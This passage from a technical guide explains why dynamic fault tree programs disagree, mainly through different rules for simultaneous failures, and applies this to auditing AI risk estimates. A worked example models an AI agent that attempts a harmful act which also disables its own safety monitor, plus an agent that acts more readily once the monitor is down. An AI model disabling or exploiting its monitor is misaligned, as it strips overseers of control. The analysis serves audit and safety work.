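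The analyst looks for priority-AND and priority-OR gates whose inputs share a component or a trigger, and for spares that two gates could claim at once. Nested spare gates and missing dormancy factors may also be the cause.

In the station, B is under both inputs of Z. The computers are under an AND gate, where failure order doesn't matter, so they can't contribute to a semantic difference. The probability that B fails while A still works is 0.3760, exactly the gap between P and Q. If the search had found no shared cause, a misread gate or a programming fault would have been a more likely explanation.

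### Run small test trees

The next table lists the test trees from the earlier sections. The mission time is 1, and A and B have rates of 0.1 and 0.5 unless the original file gives others. The first three trees have only one right answer, so they test for errors in a program. The others show which rules the program follows.

| Test tree | Answers and their meaning |
|---|---|
| PAND(A,B) | 0.0175 correct; 0.0200 inputs reversed; 0.0374 treated as AND |
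| AND(A,B) with a sequence enforcer, A first | 0.0206 correct; 0.0374 enforcer ignored |
| Spare gate over E1, E2 and E3, where E1 triggers E3 | 0.0047 correct; 0.0952 Galileo's old fault |
| Cold spare gate (`csp`) with no `dorm`, both rates 0.1 | 0.0047 cold; 0.0091 hot |
| Insulation, short circuit and breaker | 0.0020 enforcer only restricts the order; 0.0206 enforcer can fail |
| PAND(OR(A,B),B) | 0.3935 tie counts; 0.0175 it does not; 0.2055 coin toss |
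| The same, with a one-input OR gate above the second B | 0.3935 or 0.0175 fixed rule; both as a range if the order is open |
| PAND(A,B), where B triggers A | 0.3935 dependency first; 0.0175 gate first, or ties excluded |
| PAND(A,B), where T triggers both | 0.0916 tie counts; 0.0197 it does not; both as a range if the order is open; 0.0556 coin toss |
| Spare race under a PAND gate | 0 minimum; 0.0902 maximum; 0.0451 coin toss |
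| Two radios with a shared battery | 0 late claiming; 0.0128 early claiming |
| Spare gate with a repairable first component | 0.0205 returns to it; 0.0902 does not |

P returns 0.0175 for the simplest tree, PAND(A,B), which shows that it takes order into account. The station result alone could not show this, because Z would be equivalent to B if it were an AND gate, and a program that treated `pand` as `and` would also print 0.3935. P returns 0.3935 for the shared component and 0.0175 for the dependency, the pattern expected from Storm. Q returns 0.0175 for all three trees.

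Q's result for the shared component has two possible explanations. Q's PAND gate may exclude ties, or B's failure may reach Z before X has failed. The version with the extra OR gate can help distinguish between these explanations if the analyst computes both the minimum and the maximum.

Simulators need few runs for these tests if the analyst changes the rates. With a rate of 1,000 for B, the tree with the shared component fails with a probability of almost 1 if the tie counts and 0.0001 if it doesn't. A hundred runs are enough to tell the two apart. The tests don't always require an installation either, since DFTCalc also runs in a browser, according to the University of Twente's *What is DFTCalc?*

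### Cut the tree down

The analyst now removes one part of the disputed tree at a time, runs both programs on the rest, and keeps each removal that leaves a disagreement. Removing the control computers leaves the station's answers at 0.3935 and 0.0175. Removing A as well leaves a tree with a single component:

```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "X" "B";
"X" or "B";
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

P prints 0.3935, Q prints 0, and R records no failures in a million runs. The model is now easy to solve by hand. B fails with probability 0.3935 and X fails at the same instant, so the only remaining question is whether Z fails when its inputs fail together.

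In a large tree, Storm's `--modularisation` option can speed up the search for the cause, because it prints a probability for each independent part. For the HECS example at time 500, it prints 0.0454 for the processors, 0.2592 for each memory unit, 0.0050 for each bus, 0.2212 for the interface hardware and 0.2592 for the interface software. Combining them by hand gives 0.5117, the same as Storm's total. If another program gave a different probability only for the processors, the analyst could ignore the rest of the tree.

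Deleting parts of a tree is safer than rewriting them. A rule from Junges, Guck and colleagues replaces a PAND gate whose first input is an OR gate with two PAND gates under an OR gate. It turns PAND(OR(A,B),B) into OR(PAND(A,B),PAND(B,B)). In a program that works with signals, B's single signal reaches both inputs of PAND(B,B) in the same step, so that gate might fail even though the original tree would not have.

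### Change only the priorities

Tools P and Q may differ in how they read files, the semantics they assign to gates, and how they solve the resulting process. The analyst can vary the semantics alone by translating the tree into a Petri net and solving it several times with the same program, changing only the priorities that determine which gate responds first.

Giving X the higher priority should reproduce P's 0.3935, and giving Z the higher priority should reproduce Q's 0.0175. If both do, the order of propagation is enough to explain the gap. If either answer matches no setting, the analyst has to look for another cause.

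Storm can export such a net. Storm's *GSPN semantics for DFTs* gives the command, which for the station would be:

```
storm-dft -dft station.dft --gspn --to-pnpro station.pnpro
```

Storm added the translation in version 1.2.1, and version 1.11.1.1 still includes it in the source file *DftToGspnTransformator.h*. The function in that file accepts a priority for each element of the tree, but the published command doesn't set any. A practical alternative is to edit the exported file in GreatSPN, a graphical program for Petri nets. Storm can read GreatSPN's project files and has a separate program for nets, `storm-gspn`. Its Python interface can also export nets for GreatSPN or in PNML, a standard format.

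The analyst should solve the exported net once before editing it. The translation calculates its own default priorities, which may not match the rules Storm uses when it analyses the tree directly.

Priorities cannot reproduce every difference in semantics. In the nets of Junges and colleagues, an exclusive PAND gate and late claiming of spares need different places or transitions, and the nets do not cover repairs. The reverse experiment, solving an unchanged net with another program, keeps the semantics fixed and tests the solver. Junges and colleagues name SHARPE, SMART and GreatSPN as mature programs for this purpose.

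### Where the procedure fails

The procedure works poorly for old results from Galileo because nobody can run the test trees in it. An analyst can only compare its printed answers with those predicted from the published rules. Commercial programs may not document their semantics, but anyone with a licence can still run the test trees. An update to the program could change the results.

When only one program can solve the full tree, the analyst can compare programs on a smaller version, for example one with two identical computers instead of five. The analyst can also split the tree. Basgöze and colleagues solve dynamic subtrees separately and replace each with a basic event that has the same failure probability, which leaves a static tree. An analyst could check the small dynamic parts in several fault tree programs and the static remainder in programs such as SCRAM and XFTA. Splitting doesn't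 help if most of the tree is one large dynamic part.

Several causes can also offset one another. Suppose the station's rates are per day and the mission lasts one day, but someone has given P a mission of one hour. P then returns 0.0206, only 18% above Q's 0.0175, because the wrong mission time hides most of the difference in semantics. If the analyst makes both missions twenty times longer, the answers become 0.341 and 0.167. Two errors rarely cancel at every mission time, so comparing results at several times and running the test trees is worthwhile even when the programs seem to agree.

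### Why not vote or take an average?

A majority vote among the three programs would give the wrong answer for the station. Two of them give about 0.0175, but the right answer is 0.3935 because a tie has to count in this station.

A vote among programs can help when they all address the same question and their errors are independent. Here P and Q each solve a different process correctly, so a vote only counts how many installed programs use each set of rules. If R reads files through Q's translator, as DFTRES does with DFTCalc, R's result adds no evidence about what the gates mean. The majority can also be wrong when the programs follow the same rules, as when the Galileo team wrongly blamed the static solver because two Markov solvers agreed.

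The three outputs average 0.143, which is not the answer under any of the rules discussed here. Adding a second program that uses Storm's rules would raise the average to 0.205, even though the station is unchanged. Averaging makes sense for two simulators that sample the same process, because combining their runs reduces sampling error.

An analyst who doesn't know whether a tie counts in the real system can also combine the two answers, but the weights have to come from evidence about that system. If the wiring diagrams make it 90% likely that the tie counts, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.3935 + 0.1 × 0.0175 = 0.356. Reporting the highest output instead does not guarantee an upper bound, because every program could have left out the same cause of failure.

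## Checking quantitative AI risk claims

Researchers have begun to estimate risks from AI with methods borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. No published estimate of AI risk seems to use a dynamic fault tree. The closest work is the toolchain from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, which builds such trees for a drone under attack. An auditor may still see a dynamic fault tree in an AI risk estimate before long, because AI developers rely on monitors, fallbacks and shut-off switches, and whether these work often depends on what fails first. The methods already in use also contain rules that can change the answer without anyone noticing.

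### How researchers put numbers on AI risk

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible accident into a chain of events and estimates how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no failure records from which to calculate precise probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues think ordinary fault trees can fall short for AI because a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody included in the tree.

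In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) quantify the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, twice, so the team had a language model play five different experts for the other scenarios. They then drew random values from the estimates many times (Monte Carlo simulation) to obtain a distribution of expected annual losses. The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against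 using the exact numbers for decisions yet. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method in full.

These models are *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe another such network, which estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. They find no agreement on which kind of model suits which risk, and warn that results from different kinds are hard to compare.

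Numbers can also appear in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, which don't usually produce probabilities. A figure like "less than one in a thousand per year" could support a decision to deploy, and readers would see the figure but not the program that calculated it.

### Who audits the numbers

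Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in AI safety, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

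The audit covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework and with the law's rules on publishing it. The law does not require the developer to calculate a probability of catastrophe, so an auditor could complete the audit without checking one. But if the framework sets a numerical limit on risk, the developer has to comply with it, and the auditor has a reason to ask how the developer calculated its figure. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that states its assumptions about simultaneous failures would find it easier to rely on that exception.

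The developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report but may redact trade secrets and security details, so the public will see less than the auditor does. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Outsiders may therefore be unable to recalculate a published probability.

Federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House plan in September 2026 that relies on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors. Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies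 could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. An auditor with no experience of reliability software could easily accept a probability it prints as a fact about the system.

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the term. Experts at their workshop thought developers should supply at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators should test them. They also thought no organisation should both help a developer and audit it.

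### A monitor that the agent can disable

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent for a year with a monitor that is meant to stop harmful acts. The monitor breaks down by itself at a rate of 0.01 per year, and the agent attempts a harmful act at the same rate. Harm counts only if the monitor is down before or when the agent acts. The act itself also disables the monitor. The developer has set a limit of one in a thousand for the year and writes this file:

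```
toplevel "Harm";
"Harm" pand "Down" "Act";
"Down" or "Fault" "Act";
"Fault" lambda=0.01 dorm=0.0;
"Act" lambda=0.01 dorm=0.0;
```

This is Katoen's tree with new names and rates. If a tie counts as a failure, as it does under Storm's rules, every harmful act succeeds and the probability is $1 - e^{-0.01}$ = 0.00995, about ten times the limit. If it does not, as under DFTCalc's rules, the monitor has to break down by itself before the agent acts, and the formula for PAND(A,B) gives 0.00005, a twentieth of the limit.

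The developer could also pass or fail using a single program, depending on how the tree is written. As with Katoen's tree, replacing the OR gate with a functional dependency in Storm, so that "Act" triggers "Fault", should change the answer, in this case from 0.00995 to 0.00005. Both files look like fair descriptions of the same system.

The right figure depends on how the monitor works. The words "before or when" seem to require 0.00995, but whoever wrote them may not have considered this. If the monitor only reads logs after the event, an agent that disables it in the same step leaves nothing to read them, so the tie should count and the system breaks the limit. If every act has to wait for the monitor's approval, the attack on the monitor has to wait too. A working monitor can then block it, and 0.00005 is the better answer.

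A real monitor will probably block only some of these attacks. Write c for the fraction it blocks. The probability of harm is then

$$0.00005 + (1 - c) \times 0.0099$$

where 0.0099 is the probability that the agent acts while the monitor still works. The system meets the limit if c is at least 0.904. This gives the auditor something to test, because the developer can stage attacks on the monitor and count how many it stops. Neither program could have supplied the value of c, and both leave it out of the printed result.

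### What to ask the developer for

An auditor who receives only the figure 0.00005 cannot tell which system it describes. The following material would be enough to find out:

- The tree file, with a description of the real system. The five lines above show that "Act" feeds both inputs of the PAND gate, and the description should explain what happens then.
- The program, its version, the options used and the mission time.
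- A written statement of how the program treats simultaneous failures and spares, with its results on a few small test trees. For spares, the statement should cover who gets a shared spare and whether a spare can fail while it waits.
- The error tolerance, and whether it is absolute or relative. An absolute tolerance of 0.0001 would be twice the lower answer in the example.
- A second result from another method. Ideally, someone writes a simulation from the description of the system without looking at the tree file. In 10,000 simulated years, about 100 would end in harm under one reading and probably none under the other.
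- The lowest and highest probability wherever the model leaves a choice open.
- The source of each failure rate, with its range of uncertainty.

If the two results differ, the auditor can check the input, the tolerance and the shared causes in turn, as for the pumping station.

The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict copying and require review at its own premises. The auditor may therefore need to have the second program installed there. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be sensitive. In this example, the auditor can find the shared cause from the structure alone, and needs the rates only to see how much it matters.

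### Do uncertain inputs matter more?

A developer might reply that nobody knows the rates well enough for such details to matter. Experts do disagree widely about AI risk. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The model's probability estimates stayed within 15% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These are differences between groups, and individual experts may well be further apart.

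A factor of ten is still much smaller than the factor of 200 between the two readings of the monitor file. But the factor of 200 depends on the monitor's reliability. The next table keeps the agent's rate at 0.01 per year and changes only the rate at which the monitor breaks down.

| Monitor's failure rate per year | Tie counts | Tie does not count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00005 | 201 |
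| 0.1 | 0.00995 | 0.00048 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.00995 | 0.00093 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00366 | 2.7 |

Disagreement between programs therefore matters more than a tenfold disagreement among experts unless the monitor breaks down more often than about once in five years. If no cause can reach both inputs of an order-dependent gate and no spares are in dispute, the programs should agree, and all the uncertainty comes from the values entered into them.

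Uncertainty about several inputs can also build up. Suppose both rates in the original example could be ten times higher or lower. If the tie does not count, the answer is roughly half the product of the two rates, so it ranges from 0.0000005 to 0.0045, a 9,000-fold range. If the tie counts, only the agent's rate matters, and the answer ranges from 0.0010 to 0.095. The inputs now widen the range of answers more than the choice of program does, but the choice of program still determines whether the system breaks the limit in most cases. If each rate is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the system breaks the limit in almost every case under the first program's rules and in about 6% of cases under the second's.

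The developer could also argue that only comparisons matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models can be useful despite very different totals if they agree on which safety measure helps most. The two readings of the monitor file fail this test too:

| Safety measure | Tie counts | Tie does not count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00995 | 0.00005 |
| Monitor breaks down half as often | 0.00995 | 0.000025 |
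| Agent attempts harm half as often | 0.00499 | 0.000025 |
| Agent's act can no longer disable the monitor | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

If a tie counts, protecting the monitor from the agent is by far the best measure, and making the monitor more reliable has no effect. If a tie does not count, protecting the monitor has no effect, and making it more reliable halves the risk. A developer with the wrong reading could therefore spend the safety budget on the one measure that has no effect. The difference would still show up in the broad bands of Wisakanto and colleagues, because the two answers are more than two orders of magnitude apart.

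Uncertainty in the inputs is usually visible, unlike a program's interpretation of the tree. An analyst can draw both rates at random, run the small tree a thousand times and report the spread. If all the runs use the same program, however, the range doesn't show how the result would change under the other interpretation. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* offers another way to carry vague estimates through an ordinary fault tree, but leaves the extension to dynamic trees to future work. Finding out what the monitor does when the agent attacks it is also often easier than estimating how often the agent will try, because an engineer can usually work out the monitor's response from the design.

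Some assumptions matter more than the rule for ties. For example, the file gives the agent a constant rate, as it might for a pump, but an agent that notices the monitor is down might act much more readily. If its rate then rose from 0.01 to 1 per year, the probability of harm would be 0.0037 even without counting ties, which exceeds the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues argue more generally that calculations based on mean time between failures are insufficient for systems that can discover and exploit their own failure modes. An auditor should ask whether the agent's behaviour can depend on the state of the monitor before checking the third digit of any result.

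### Bayesian and Monte Carlo models

The models of Murray and colleagues have no clock and no PAND gates. An attack succeeds if every required tactic succeeds, in any order, so two programs cannot disagree about ties. The probabilities in an ordinary Bayesian network fully determine the answer, so correct programs should differ only by numerical error. The analyst still has to decide whether a monitor that the agent disables counts as working when the agent acts, but must write that decision into a table of probabilities, where an auditor can find it.

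As in a spare race, the result under other rules can depend on how someone settles an open choice. When several techniques could each complete a step, Murray and colleagues distinguish OR, where the attacker can try them all, from CHOICE, where the attacker can try only one. If two independent techniques succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the step succeeds with probability 0.44 under OR. Under CHOICE, the probability is 0.3 if the attacker picks the better technique and 0.25 if the attacker picks at random.

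The wording of a question to experts can also affect the result. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability that each tactic succeeds given success in the previous one, and multiply the answers. They argue that this is exact because failure in any tactic makes the attack fail. The product is exact only if "success in the previous one" means that all earlier tactics succeeded, or if the tactics before the previous one add no information. Suppose each of three tactics succeeds half the time, the first and third always succeed or fail together because they need the same skill, and the second is independent. The attack succeeds with probability 0.25. An expert who considers only the second tactic would give 0.5 for the third, and the product would be 0.125. Murray and colleagues make each estimate depend on the AI's benchmark score, which removes some of this error but not all of it, since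 attackers differ in other skills too. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independent parameters, which they consider rarely justified.

The simulation needs a rule for combining experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves each of the four factors unchanged, and another thinks it multiplies each by ten. Murray and colleagues draw all factors from one expert at a time, which gives an average increase of (1 + 10,000)/2, or about 5,000-fold. A program that picked an expert separately for each factor would give 5.5⁴, or about 915-fold. Both results would be Monte Carlo estimates from the same data. Drawing from one expert at a time is better here because it preserves the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others.

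Ties return once a model includes time. Jackson and colleagues criticise current models as snapshots and mention variables for successive time steps, or simulations of interacting agents, as possible remedies. With time steps, two events in the same step look simultaneous even if they happened days apart. If the agent's act did not disable the monitor, the exact answer to the example would be 0.00005 under any tie rule. A model with one step for the whole year would return 0.0001 if ties count and zero if they do not. With ten steps, the answers would be 0.000054 and 0.000045. Shorter steps make these accidental ties rarer. If the act does disable the monitor, the two events share a step however short it is, so the model needs a rule for ties.
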